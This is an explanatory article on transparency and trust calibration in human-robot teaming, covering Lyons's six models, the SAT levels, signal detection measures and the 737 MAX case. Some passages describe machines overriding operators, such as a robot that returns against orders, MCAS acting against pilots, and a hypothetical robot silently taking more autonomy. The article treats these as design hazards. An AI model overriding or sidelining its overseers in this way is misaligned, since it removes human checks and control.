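# Transparency in human-robot interaction: how a robot's signals show its reasoning and shape operators' trust

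## What transparency and calibrated trust mean

In human-robot interaction, transparency is the extent to which a machine lets the person working with it see what it is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen next. Designers had little need for the idea when robots were remote-controlled tools, because a person steering a drone by joystick knows why it turned left. But if the drone's software chooses the route, the person who set the goal may not know why it turned. A machine teammate is a robot or software agent that shares a task with a person and makes some of the decisions itself. The operator is that person, whether she works beside the machine, supervises it from a distance or takes its advice. Many experiments in the field use no physical robot, only decision aids, which are programs that recommend an option for the operator to accept or reject.

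Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, gives an example from search and rescue. A flying robot has a mission with a fixed order: travel to the search area, look for victims, check them for signs of life, notify emergency crews, and return to base. During the mission, it hovers over one spot for a long time. An operator who knows the robot is checking for life signs will expect this and leave it alone, but if she knows it should be returning to base, she will suspect a fault. Without knowing the phase, she can't tell whether the robot is working, and she may interrupt a rescue or wait on a machine that has failed. The current phase is one item in Lyons's model, which sorts what a robot should convey into six kinds of information. Showing the phase on a screen would be enough here, provided the display is accurate. Software that simply copied the phase from the mission plan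 would still show "identify life signs" after the sensor had failed.

### Seeing through and seeing into

Engineers use the word "transparency" in two nearly opposite senses. In the seeing-through sense, users stop noticing a transparent machine. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) gives the example of teleoperation, in which an operator with little delay, good feedback and an immersive display can handle distant objects as if no robot stood in between. In the seeing-into sense, the operator can see what the machine is doing, why it is doing it and what it will do next.

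Philosophers of technology have noticed the same ambiguity. In *Varieties of Transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart call the first sense "transparency-in-use" and the second "reflective transparency", and they quote Michael Wheeler's observation that a device can have either without the other. For example, an engineer may fully understand a broken tool but still struggle to use it, and someone may use a tool without noticing it even though its inner workings are impossible to understand.

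Choosing the wrong sense of transparency can be fatal, as *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) shows with the case of the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wing than those of earlier 737s, which made pilots more likely to pitch the nose up too steeply during takeoff. Boeing wanted the new aircraft to handle like the old ones, so it added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down whenever a sensor reported too steep an angle. Boeing left MCAS out of the flight crew manual and the transition training, and the cockpit gave pilots no way to infer what the system was doing. On Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS. The pilots fought a system they could not make sense of, and both aircraft crashed.

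Skraaning and colleagues suggest that some automation may not need to show its workings. Electronic stability control in cars corrects for lost traction silently and saves thousands of lives a year, and they see little technical reason to make drivers follow what it does. Transparency seems to matter when the operator might have to step in. Boeing's designers wrongly presumed that MCAS was fail-safe and would never need a pilot's help.

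The operator of a search robot may have to step in, so she needs the kind of transparency that lets her see into the robot. Research on operators and autonomous machines usually uses "transparency" in this sense, although Skraaning and colleagues would prefer the less ambiguous "apparency". But a person who had to stay aware of everything a robot does would save no time or effort by delegating to it, as Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Journey or the Destination*. Designers therefore have to choose what to show, and to choose well they need to know what the information is supposed to do for the operator.

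### Trust, reliance, misuse and disuse

Transparency is usually meant to help the operator trust the machine appropriately. Trust is the operator's willingness to depend on the machine when something is at risk, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the operator's behavior, meaning whether they follow the machine, check it or override it.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, distinguished trust from behavior after finding that earlier authors had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or even an act. They used a model from social psychology in which beliefs about the machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention turns into behavior if circumstances allow. They defined trust as the attitude that the machine will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she stands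 to lose something. A questionnaire can hardly separate that attitude from a willingness to depend on the machine, but neither is a record of what the operator did.

The gap between trust and reliance matters because other factors also affect reliance. An operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on. Self-confidence also affects reliance. In one study that Lee and See review, errors by a car navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were more confident of finding their own way. In another, participants had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that the experimenters had modeled on the participants' own performance so that it was exactly as good. Competing tasks matter too. Operators who only had to monitor a machine caught almost all of its failures, while operators with several jobs and a highly reliable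 machine missed many. Later experiments with experienced pilots and rarer faults gave the same result.

Operators can rely on a machine too much or too little, and the standard names for these two failures come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance, in which the operator stops monitoring the machine or lets its output bias her decisions. Disuse is neglect of a machine that could have helped. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, and to designers who forget how rare the alarming condition is. Suppose a fault occurs in one of every 1,000 checks, and the alarm sounds wrongly in 1% of the checks without a fault. The crew then hears about ten false alarms for each real one, and soon ignores them all. A third term, abuse, describes designers and managers automating a function without considering what is left for the operator to do, which can lead to both misuse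 and disuse.

Lee and See give examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

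*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment with a simulated decision aid for managing uncrewed vehicles. It defines misuse as accepting the aid's incorrect advice and disuse as rejecting its correct advice.

### Why more trust is not better trust

Trust calibration is the match between an operator's trust and what the machine can do in a given situation. Lee and See show this on a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability along the diagonal. Overtrust, which leads to misuse, lies above the diagonal, and distrust, which leads to disuse, lies below it.

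An operator's trust can match a robot's average performance and still be wrong in every setting. A search robot might find 90% of survivors on open ground and 50% under trees, and spend half its time on each. An operator who expects it to find 70% wherever it flies is right about the average, but she will waste effort double-checking the open ground and miss people in the woods. Lee and See call this poor resolution, because large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. They also say trust should have specificity, which means that an operator should judge each function separately, so that she can rely on the robot's flying while doubting its hearing. Her trust should also change from moment to moment as conditions do.

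Raising trust therefore helps only an operator who has too little of it, and harms one who already trusts the machine too much. Lee and See's first piece of advice to designers is to "design for appropriate trust, not greater trust". A display can raise trust without conveying anything about the machine's ability, and Lee and See collected examples. Readers found a research article more trustworthy when it carried a formal photograph of its author. Cool colors and a balanced layout made an interface seem more credible. More realistic images in a target-detection system increased both trust and reliance on the system's cues, and pilots were more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures. A more useful display, tested in one experiment, used brightness to show how reliable each source of information was, and participants gave the reliable sources more weight.

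The same reasoning applies when trust falls. Kox and colleagues regard it as sensible for an operator to trust a robot less after it makes an error. They also describe a drone that leaves its planned path to avoid a collision without telling anyone. Its operator mistakes the swerve for a malfunction, loses trust and takes manual control. A trust questionnaire could show the same drop in both cases, so a researcher has to know how well the robot was performing to judge whether the drop was deserved.

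A trusting disposition is not the same as carelessness. In a study that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further study, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the evidence.

Experimenters often measure situation awareness and workload alongside trust. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) quotes Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness as perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. For the hovering robot, this means noticing that it has stopped, understanding that it is checking for life signs, and expecting it to report or move on. Workload is the mental effort that a task demands from a person with limited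 capacity; researchers measure it by ratings, eye movements or performance on a second task. Van de Merwe and colleagues explain why transparency might raise or lower workload, since extra information takes effort to read but may spare the operator the effort of working out what the machine is doing.

### Measuring whether operators can tell good advice from bad

An experimenter who runs a decision aid knows which of its recommendations were correct, so she can score an operator's reliance directly. The hit rate, H, is the share of correct advice that the operator accepts. F is the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts, and the share rejected, called the correct rejection rate, is 1 − F. A high F indicates misuse, and a low H indicates disuse.

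Neither number means much alone, because an operator who accepts everything has a perfect hit rate but catches no errors. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study the limits of the senses, combines the two. *Beyond detection rate* describes the basic picture, which also applies to advice. Correct advice seems more convincing to the operator on average, but not always, so correct and incorrect advice form overlapping bell curves on a scale of how convincing they seem. The operator sets a cut-off on that scale and accepts whatever falls above it.

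Two quantities describe her performance:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into the point on the standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.90) is 1.28, while shares under one half give negative values. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the operator accepts good and bad advice equally often. Response bias, c, is the position of the operator's cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves, and a negative c means that she leans towards agreeing. Shares of exactly 0 or 1 have no finite z, so experimenters adjust them slightly. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, someone who accepted all n wrong recommendations would get an F of (n − 0.5)/n.

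Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations, 75 of them correct. With display A, operators accept 80% of the correct recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones, so H = 0.80 and F = 0.50, which gives d′ = 0.84 and c = −0.42. They correctly accept 60 recommendations and correctly reject 12.5 on average, so 72.5% of their decisions are right. This is worse than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every recommendation without looking.

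Display B adds some information about the aid's reasoning. The hit rate rises to 0.90 and F stays at 0.50, so d′ is now 1.28 and c is −0.64. Operators decide correctly 80% of the time, which is more often than if they accepted all of the aid's advice. All of the gain comes from accepting good advice that operators with display A would have rejected. Operators with display B still accept half of the wrong advice, the same share as with display A.

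Two more invented displays, for the same aid, show how much the percentage of right decisions can hide.

| Display | H | F | d′ | c | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.84 | −0.42 | 72.5% |
| B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.28 | −0.64 | 80% |
| C | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.84 | −0.86 | about 76% |
| D | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 | 80% |

Operators using display C are no better at telling good advice from bad than those using A. Their score is higher because they agree more often and the aid is usually right. Operators score 80% with both B and D, but with D they reject 20 of the 25 wrong recommendations instead of 12.5, and 15 correct ones instead of 7.5. Which of the two is better depends on the job. If a search robot reports that an area holds no survivors, rejecting a correct report means searching the area again, while accepting a wrong one may lead to a death, so D is much better.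 If an aid recommends the slightly quicker of two routes, the choice between B and D would hardly matter.

A negative value of the bias measure, c, can be appropriate. When an aid is right three times out of four, an operator who wants to make as many right decisions as possible should lean towards agreeing. Lee and See allow that relying on imperfect automation can be appropriate even though some outcomes will be wrong. c can also fall without any increase in misuse. Operators accept bad advice at the same rate (F) with displays A and B, but c is 0.22 lower with B, half the rise in d′, because the higher H moves the midpoint between the two curves. Someone who looked only at c might wrongly conclude that display B had made operators more gullible.

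This pattern occurred in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. The aid was right on 75% of trials, and each participant completed 100 trials with a sparse display and 100 with a fuller one. With the fuller display, participants had a higher hit rate, higher sensitivity (d′) and a more negative response criterion (c), but their correct rejection rate did not detectably change.

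## Lyons's model: six kinds of information a robot should convey

When Lyons proposed his model in 2013, few experiments had measured how transparency affects people working with robots, and each defined it narrowly. Kim and Hinds treated transparency as knowing why a robot had behaved unexpectedly. They found that transparency led people to blame the robot more and other people less, especially when the robot had more autonomy. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands treated it as knowing how reliable a system was. Dzindolet and colleagues found that people's trust in an aid that looked for targets in woodland scenes wavered after its errors, but recovered faster when they learned why it had failed. Lyons counts this as better-calibrated trust, though a faster recovery is an improvement only if the aid still deserves the trust.

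Lyons saw merit in all of this work, but he objected that researchers had reduced transparency to explanations of odd behavior, reliability figures or accounts of a system's analysis, and had studied each of these alone. An operator on a real mission needs them together, and she also needs information that none of those experiments covered, such as whether she or the robot is supposed to call for help.

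Lyons instead lists six kinds of information and calls each one a "model". Four make up robot-to-human transparency, which is what the system conveys about its purpose, task, analysis and surroundings. The other two make up robot-of-human transparency, which is what the system conveys about its understanding of the team's roles and the person's state. Lyons uses "system" to mean more than the robot itself, and he allows for the information to reach the operator before, during or after the mission.

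Lyons's search-and-rescue mission can illustrate each kind. Suppose an earthquake has hit a mountain valley, and an operator at a command post supervises the flying robot. The mission phases and sensor problems come from Lyons, but the messages below are invented.

### Purpose, task, analysis and surroundings

The intentional model covers why the robot exists and the general rules for how it treats people. Lyons compares these rules to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, and wants operators to know the robot's "programmed" moral philosophy, including its priorities. If a robot can override an order, the operator should know beforehand when and why it might do so. A robot's appearance sometimes hints at its purpose, but software inside a car has no body of its own. Before takeoff, the operator in the valley might read: "This aircraft searches for living people and reports where they are.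 It does not report bodies. It will turn back when its battery falls to 20%, even if the operator orders it to continue."

This message should prevent two errors. An operator who didn't know about the battery rule could mistake the return for a fault and stop using a robot that was working as designed. If she thought the robot reported everyone it found, dead or alive, she could take the lack of a report as proof that a collapsed house was empty.

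The task model covers what the robot is doing now, including the steps of the task, the current goal, progress towards it, what the robot can do under present conditions, and any errors it has detected. The hovering robot in the previous section needed to convey only its current phase. The robot in Lyons's mountain example needs to convey more, because its sensors detect signs of life less reliably in that terrain. An operator who knows this can send a different aircraft or a search party on foot, or let the robot continue and expect less of it. The robot might report, "Checking for life signs in sector 4 of 9. The sensor is less reliable on mountain slopes, so a negative result here needs a second check."

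The danger here is overtrust. Suppose one sector in five holds a survivor, and the robot never reports a survivor who isn't there. On open ground it finds 90% of survivors. If it searches 100 such sectors, it finds 18 of the 20 survivors and reports the other 82 sectors as empty, two of them wrongly. On the slopes it finds only half the survivors, so it reports 90 of 100 sectors as empty, ten of them wrongly. The screen shows "no life signs" in both places, but that report is wrong about one time in 41 on open ground and one time in nine on the slopes.

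A robot can give this warning only if it has some estimate of its own limits. Lyons thinks a robot that could identify its own mistakes would greatly help operators calibrate their reliance, but he admits that such self-monitoring may be highly complex for tasks that aren't physical. This difficulty matters more than his brief treatment suggests. If a robot reports only the errors it detects, an undetected error looks the same as success, and an operator who has learned to wait for warnings may check less than before.

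The analytical model covers how the robot makes decisions. Lyons imagines a robot that combines satellite images with data from ground sensors to locate emergency zones. An operator who knows this, and knows that the ground sensors are compromised, can take more manual control of where the robot goes. In the valley, the robot might report, "Sector 5 comes next because satellite images show collapsed roofs there and ground sensors have picked up movement." The operator has just heard that a landslide buried half the ground sensors, so she checks the images herself before approving the flight.

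Without the reasons, she would have had to accept or reject the recommendation based on the robot's record, which may be excellent. The reasons help keep her from trusting a sound method when one of its inputs is no longer correct. Unlike the warning about mountain slopes, this message works even though the robot has not detected a problem, because it lists the robot's sources and the operator supplies the missing fact. But she has to know that fact and see why it matters, which may be a lot to ask of someone under time pressure.

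The environment model covers the robot's information about its surroundings: terrain, weather, possible threats and time limits. Lyons describes a robot that climbs to avoid hostile forces, although its sensors work less well at height. If the robot conveys both facts, its human teammates can place less trust in what it reports from that height. The robot over the valley faces a threat from wind, and it reports: "Strong gusts below the ridge. Flying 80 meters higher than planned, where the life-sign sensor is weaker. Dark in 50 minutes."

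Without this message, an operator may keep trusting the robot as much as she did in calm air. She may also assume that it has detected something it hasn't. If she can see smoke drifting across the next sector but the robot reports only wind, she can tell that it hasn't detected the smoke and act before it flies in.

### The team's roles and the operator's state

Lyons based the two robot-of-human models partly on car safety systems that monitor for signs of unsafe driving and may intervene. He argues that, to work properly, such a system needs information about which measures of the driver relate to performance, who is responsible for which task, and what the driver is trying to do.

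The teamwork model covers who does what. Lyons divides the work into four stages borrowed from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. He also borrows their levels of automation, which run from full human control to full autonomy. The robot should convey which tasks it is responsible for, which belong to the operator, and its current level of autonomy. Lyons would also let the operator switch between levels when time is short. A message in the valley might read: "The robot flies and searches on its own. The operator approves each new sector and confirms each casualty before the robot notifies the emergency crews."

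Otherwise, a robot might find a woman under a fallen wall and wait for confirmation, while the operator sees its report and assumes that an ambulance is on its way. The report is correct, but nobody comes to help. The operator is right to trust the robot to search, but she has also trusted it to call for help, which isn't its job.

The human state model covers the operator's cognitive, emotional and physical condition. Lyons suggests that if a robot senses its operator is overloaded, it might recommend taking on more autonomy while she recovers. If it senses frustration, anger or fear, it might ask whether she needs help or more information. If it senses fatigue, it might alert her, or take control if her tiredness endangers someone. In the valley, a message might read, "Four casualty reports have gone unanswered for over three minutes. Should the robot choose its own sectors until the operator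 catches up?"

The message lets the operator correct the robot's judgment of her. The reports may be waiting because she doubts them and is comparing each one with the video, not because she is overloaded. If the robot mistook that delay for overload and gave itself more freedom without telling her, it would remove a human check while she was carrying it out. Even if she is overloaded, giving the robot more freedom is risky because she is badly placed to judge whether it deserves it. Lyons doesn't discuss how accurately a robot would have to sense these states before acting on them.

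Lyons's account also conflates what the robot does about a person's state with what it conveys about that state, and a designer has to keep these separate. Later writers have read him in different ways. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) describes robot-of-human transparency as the machine communicating its awareness of others to the operator, which fits his definition. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe it as information passing from the human to the automation. *A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer* (2024) goes further, with a study in which the robot acts on information it receives from the person. A robot could act on that information very well without telling the person anything. If it made an exercise easier because it had judged her to be tired, she would need a message to know why.

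### Training and interface

Lyons proposes two ways to get the six kinds of information to the operator, one of which is training. Teaching people about the system can convey its purpose and how it analyzes data, neither of which changes much during a mission. Practicing with the robot, in staged exercises or on the job, can establish the task, environment and teamwork models and show how the robot adapts its behavior to a person's state. The operator in the valley would learn the battery rule in a classroom, so she wouldn't need to see it on the screen while looking for survivors.

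Lyons warns researchers to treat brief studies with novices cautiously, because a deep understanding of a robot could change how people see it and rely on it. A message that helps a newcomer might add nothing for someone who has worked with the robot for a year. Lyons also cites a study by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, in which people adopted good calibration strategies more readily with unreliable automation than with highly reliable automation, which tended to make them complacent. Trainers might therefore help operators by letting them see a robot fail, though Lyons recommends only that trainers teach operators its limitations in a given context.

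The other route is the interface, which he divides into information displays, spoken or written exchanges, and physical signals such as gestures. A map can combine the robot's position, its task and the local conditions, and a display can show who is currently responsible for each task. He adds that too much information, or an unintuitive display, may confuse and frustrate people.

Lyons and Havig (2014), in *Transparency in a Human-Machine Context*, turned the list into more concrete proposals. They grouped the six models under two aims. Shared intent covers the robot's purpose and its social attitude towards the people around it, and shared awareness covers the rest. Their suggestions for shared awareness include a flow diagram of the mission, with a marker that moves as the robot finishes each step. The diagram could also show which steps belong to the robot and which to the operator.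 If the robot can't complete a step, it should report the obstacle and, where possible, the reason. If the signal drops out, the map should show a range of possible positions based on the robot's earlier waypoints.

They also propose a health display modeled on a hospital's status board, with the most important information highlighted. They reason that an aircraft may be able to monitor its own fuel but unable to hand its job over to another aircraft, so a person has to see the problem early enough to send a replacement.

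Lyons and Havig pay particular attention to robots that depart from the plan. They mention the robots that surveyed damage after the 2011 tsunami in Japan and the 2013 typhoon in the Philippines. A robot looking for people in need would have to be free to change its route, but an operator who didn't understand the change might override it. Lyons and Havig recommend a quick debrief, like a report to a commanding officer, that covers when the mission changed, why it changed, and what the change did or didn't accomplish. Details can follow if the operator wants them. In the valley, the robot might report that it left sector 5 at 14:10 to follow a heat source, found two survivors, and has half of sector 5 still to search. The last part is easy to forget, but without it the operator might cross sector 5 off her list.

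Their proposals for shared intent are more doubtful. They suggest that a robot recommending a change of plan could say that the change is in the operator's best interests, given its assessment of her goals. This might make the robot seem benevolent. But the robot would say the same thing whether its recommendation was good or bad, so the statement can't help her judge the recommendation, and if it has any effect, it may only make her agree more often. Later experiments have tested such statements. A debrief's content, by contrast, varies with what the robot did, and she can check parts of it.

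Appearance raises a similar problem. Lyons and Havig want a robot's looks to match its function as closely as possible, and they cite an experiment by Eyssel and Hegel on robots with typically male or female features. People judged a robot with short hair more suitable for security and repair work, and one with long hair more suitable for caregiving. Lyons and Havig rightly take this as evidence that appearance shapes expectations. It also shows that appearance can easily create unfounded expectations, since hair length doesn't affect a robot's ability to make repairs. Lyons and Havig present their proposals as ideas for the research community to discuss and eventually test.

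### What the list leaves open

Lyons's model is useful as a checklist. Boeing's manual and training for the 737 MAX initially omitted MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down against the pilots' wishes. A designer working through the list would have found that omission under the intentional model, which covers whether people know that a machine may override them. The crew of Lion Air 610 needed that information before the flight, because an explanation after the software acted would have come too late.

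But the list doesn't help a designer set priorities. The six sample messages come to about 150 words for one robot at one moment. An operator supervising four robots would face about 600, and many of those words would be out of date before she reached them. Lyons says that too much information can confuse people, and Lyons and Havig add that information can increase uncertainty when it overloads users or is irrelevant to them. They say that its type and amount must suit the situation but give no rule for choosing either. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, a review for the Australian defence department, Bhaskara (2017) found the experimental evidence unclear on what type of information to provide and how much. In the studies reviewed, information about a machine's reasoning generally improved performance, but in some of them further information made performance worse.

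A designer using Lyons's list alone could put "sensor weak on slopes" on a screen, in a spoken warning or in a training manual, and any of these would satisfy the task model. Newer frameworks try to fill in some of what the list leaves out. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) sorts messages by their level of transparency, by how abstractly they describe the task, and by the channel that carries them. It also ties the right level to the user's familiarity with the task and to the phase of the work.

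The six categories also overlap. Lyons puts sensors that work poorly in mountains under the task model, because they concern what the robot can do, but puts sensors that work poorly at altitude under the environment model. In both cases, a change in conditions has changed the robot's abilities. Lyons says that combining the two kinds of awareness will be key. The overlap hardly matters to a designer, who can show the warning once whichever category it belongs to, but it matters a good deal to an experimenter who wants to find out whether information about the environment helps by itself.

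The lack of measurable predictions is more serious. Lyons expects all this information to help people calibrate their reliance, but he doesn't say which measure should change, or by how much. An experiment based on the compromised ground sensors could test a more specific prediction. Every operator would know that the ground sensors had failed. Some of the robot's recommendations would rely on those sensors and others on satellite images, but only half of the operators would see which source each recommendation used. If the analytical model works as Lyons hopes, the operators who see the sources should reject more of the wrong recommendations and still accept the right ones, so their sensitivity (d′) should be higher. If seeing the sources only made them warier, they would reject more recommendations whether right or wrong, and their response bias (c) would change.

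Running such tests for the whole model would be laborious, because each of the six kinds of information can be present or absent, which makes 64 possible displays. Most researchers have chosen other starting points. Of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, eight used the SAT model, which arranges information in three levels, and one used Lyons's. Levels are probably more convenient for experimenters, who can add them one at a time, whereas Lyons's categories have no particular order.

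### A driving study built on the model

The one experiment based on Lyons's model concerned automated driving. In *Principles of transparency for autonomous vehicles*, Pokam Meguia, Debernard and colleagues (2019) studied what a self-driving car should show its driver so that she could take over properly. They used augmented reality, which lays graphics over the driver's view of the road. In an earlier paper, *Designing Human-Machine Interface for Autonomous Vehicles*, Debernard, Chauvin and colleagues (2016) worked out what information a car should display to make a lane change transparent. They started from Cognitive Work Analysis, a method for mapping the goals and constraints of a job, and combined it with ideas about cooperation between people and machines.

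According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the interface showed when the autonomous mode was available, what the car was doing, why it carried out a maneuver and what it perceived. These roughly match Lyons's teamwork, task, analytical and environment models. None of this information concerns the driver's fatigue or workload.

The team tested five interfaces with 45 participants. The interfaces differed in which of four functions they displayed: acquiring information, analyzing it, making a decision and carrying out the action. These are essentially the four stages that Lyons borrowed for dividing work between a person and a robot, and they don't correspond to his six kinds of information. The comparison could therefore show which stages of the car's processing were worth displaying, but not which of the six kinds of information had helped.

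The researchers measured situation awareness, discomfort and preference, and the first results did not agree. *Principles of transparency for autonomous vehicles* nevertheless reports that an interface with no transparency did not help people understand their surroundings, and that it seemed necessary to show what the car had detected (information acquisition) and what it was doing (action execution). The case for also showing the car's analysis and decisions was weaker. Participants preferred the interface with high transparency, but the researchers said they needed more analysis before drawing final conclusions.

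Preference is a poor guide to calibration, since people may like a full display that makes them trust the car too much. Raissa Pokam told IRT SystemX, the French research institute where she worked on her doctorate, that she had started from the premise that augmented reality boosts a driver's confidence in an automated vehicle by helping the driver understand the driving environment. That premise carried the same risk. Renault used part of the work in the interface of its Symbioz prototype. The experiment could not show whether the car deserved greater confidence. Its purpose was to help drivers take over, but van de Merwe and colleagues note that the participants only monitored the car and never had to intervene.

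## The three-level SAT model and other classifications

A year after Lyons published his list, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), a team led from the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed a shorter one in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. Their SAT model sorts what a machine should convey into three levels. It follows Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (perception, understanding and anticipation), which describe what an operator knows. The SAT levels describe what a display must convey for the operator to have that knowledge about the machine.

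The team drew on the belief-desire-intention account of agents, which Rao and Georgeff set out in 1995, for the machine's side. In this account, a program's "beliefs" are the facts it has stored about the world, its "desires" are the goals it works towards, and its "intentions" are the plans it has committed to. A search robot might store the belief that roofs have collapsed in sector 5, the desire to find survivors, and the intention to fly to sector 5 next. The team also followed John Lee's advice that a display should show a machine's purpose, process and performance, with the history of each, simply enough not to overwhelm the operator.

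Level 1 covers the machine's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers the outcomes it projects, such as likely consequences and the chance of success, and how uncertain those projections are.

Suppose the robot over the earthquake valley recommends its next flight. At level 1 its message might read, "Next: search sector 5. Battery at 60%." Level 2 might add, "Satellite images show collapsed roofs there. Sector 6 is closer, but the gusts are too strong." The robot turns back when its battery falls to 20%, which leaves 40% of a full charge for a search that needs about 45%. An operator who read only the first two levels would not learn of this shortfall, and she would have no reason to object, because the choice and the reasons for it are sound. At level 3 the message would add, "Expect to turn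 back with 5% to 15% of the sector unsearched, depending on the wind," and she would then know to send a second aircraft.

Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues don't think a display always needs all three SAT levels. They suggest that when time is short, the proposed action and the projected outcome may be enough. Chen and colleagues don't discuss the drawback that an operator who can't see the reasons can't notice when a confident forecast is based on data from a broken sensor.

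Unlike Lyons, they say which measures of reliance should change. A transparent display should lead operators to accept the machine's output more often when it is right and override it more often when it is wrong. They describe these outcomes using the terms of signal detection theory. They don't expect trust to rise with transparency, and they say it should fall if the display shows that the machine is unreliable.

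They also list an outcome that the hit rate and correct rejection rate can't capture, in which an operator rightly overrides a bad plan but replaces it with another bad one. If the robot recommends searching an empty sector and the operator sends it to another empty one, she has correctly rejected its advice but still hasn't found the survivors. An experiment that only lets participants accept or reject the robot's plan would count this as a success.

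### Transparency in both directions

The 2014 model describes a machine reporting on itself. In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) argued that a machine teammate also has to convey how it understands the team, an idea they borrowed from Lyons's teamwork model. In one of their projects, a simulated robotic mule carries supplies for an infantry squad, and its display includes what the robot perceives the soldiers to be doing. A soldier who sees that the robot has misread the squad can expect its next move to be wrong too.

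Information also has to flow from the operator to the robot. In one example, a planning program bases a route on three constraints, and the operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them doesn't matter. If the program shows its reasoning, she can tell it to ignore that constraint. Otherwise she may never realize that the plan is worse than it needs to be.

The extended version, called the dynamic SAT model, also links the three levels together. In the paper's example, a vehicle has to visit a tree and then a sign. Once it chooses the tree, only the obstacles on that route matter to its reasoning, and its projections include reaching the tree. Later it gets stuck in mud on the way to the sign. Its position no longer matches its projection, so it adopts the new goal of getting out of the mud, which changes its reasoning and projections. Designers therefore need to make the levels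 update together, because a screen that showed the new goal beside the old arrival time would mislead its readers.

Part of this extension is about control more than transparency. A program could obey an instruction to drop a constraint without showing the operator anything. She learns more about its reasoning only if the display then shows how her instruction changed the plan. In 2018 the two-way version was still a proposal. The paper's experiments tested displays that informed the operator, and controls that would let her respond were left for a future study. The researchers hoped that two-way communication would help with overloaded displays, since an operator could specify what she needed.

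### Lyons's models and the SAT levels compared

The two schemes overlap, but only Lyons's analytical model has a close match among the SAT levels.

| Lyons's model | Nearest place in SAT | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Level 1, in part | SAT covers the current goal, but has no place for why the machine exists or its general rules for treating people |
| Task | Level 1 | SAT moves the machine's limits to level 2 or 3 |
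| Analytical | Level 2 | Little |
| Environment | Level 2, as constraints on the plan | The robotic mule's display puts perceived surroundings at level 1 |
| Teamwork | None in 2014; added in 2018 | The 2018 version also lets the person inform the machine |
| Human state | None in 2014; slight in 2018 | The mule shows what soldiers are doing, but not whether they are tired or overloaded |
| No separate model | Level 3 | Lyons has no category for projected outcomes |

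The flight to sector 5 shows why an operator might need both. The robot's rule about turning back at 20%, even against orders, belongs to Lyons's intentional model. An operator who learned the rule in training may not realize that it will cut this search short. If she sees only the forecast, she may plan to order the robot to keep going and discover too late that it won't obey.

SAT suits a screen that operators watch during a mission, when plans and forecasts keep changing. Lyons's list also covers information that rarely changes, so operators can learn it beforehand. Experimenters mostly test screens, which may be another reason they have preferred SAT.

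*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Jonker and colleagues, 2014) proposes that robots behave less like remote-controlled tools or independent machines and more like teammates who depend on each other. The designer starts from the work rather than the display, identifying where the person and the robot need each other, and then derives three requirements. Observability means each can see the relevant parts of the other's state. Predictability means each can anticipate the other well enough to plan around it. Directability means each can influence what the other does.

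If the valley robot can detect a warm body but needs the operator to confirm that it is a person, she needs the video and the location (observability), some idea of how long the robot will hover while it waits (predictability), and a way to send it back for a closer look (directability). She doesn't need its fuel history. The method gives designers a reason to leave information out, which neither Lyons's list nor the SAT levels do. It also covers what happens after she spots a mistake, since a display that helps her recognize a bad plan is of little use if she can't change the plan. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report that the US Defense Science Board named low observability, predictability and directability among the barriers to trust in autonomous systems.

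### The same information at different levels

In *A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models*, Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson (2020) objected that the models had not been fully validated and that researchers assign the same information to different levels.

The papers on SAT support the second complaint. Chen and colleagues list a machine's history of past performance under both level 2 and level 3. They treat a display of how much fuel a plan would use as level 2, because it helps explain the machine's choice of vehicle, but in the robotic mule's display, projected resource use is level 3. Going by the 2014 fuel example, the battery forecast for sector 5 could count as reasoning.

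The age of information has also changed levels. In 2014, an outdated weather report was an example of a limitation that level 3 should reveal. In a later experiment with RoboLeader, a program that recommends convoy routes, the researchers added the age of each report as extra reasoning, which is level 2. Similarly, one experiment on planning for uncrewed vehicles included uncertainty in level 3, while a replication made it a separate condition on top of level 3.

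These differences matter because experimenters report whether "level 3" helped. Two such results may be about quite different messages, so a reader has to check what was on the screen in each study.

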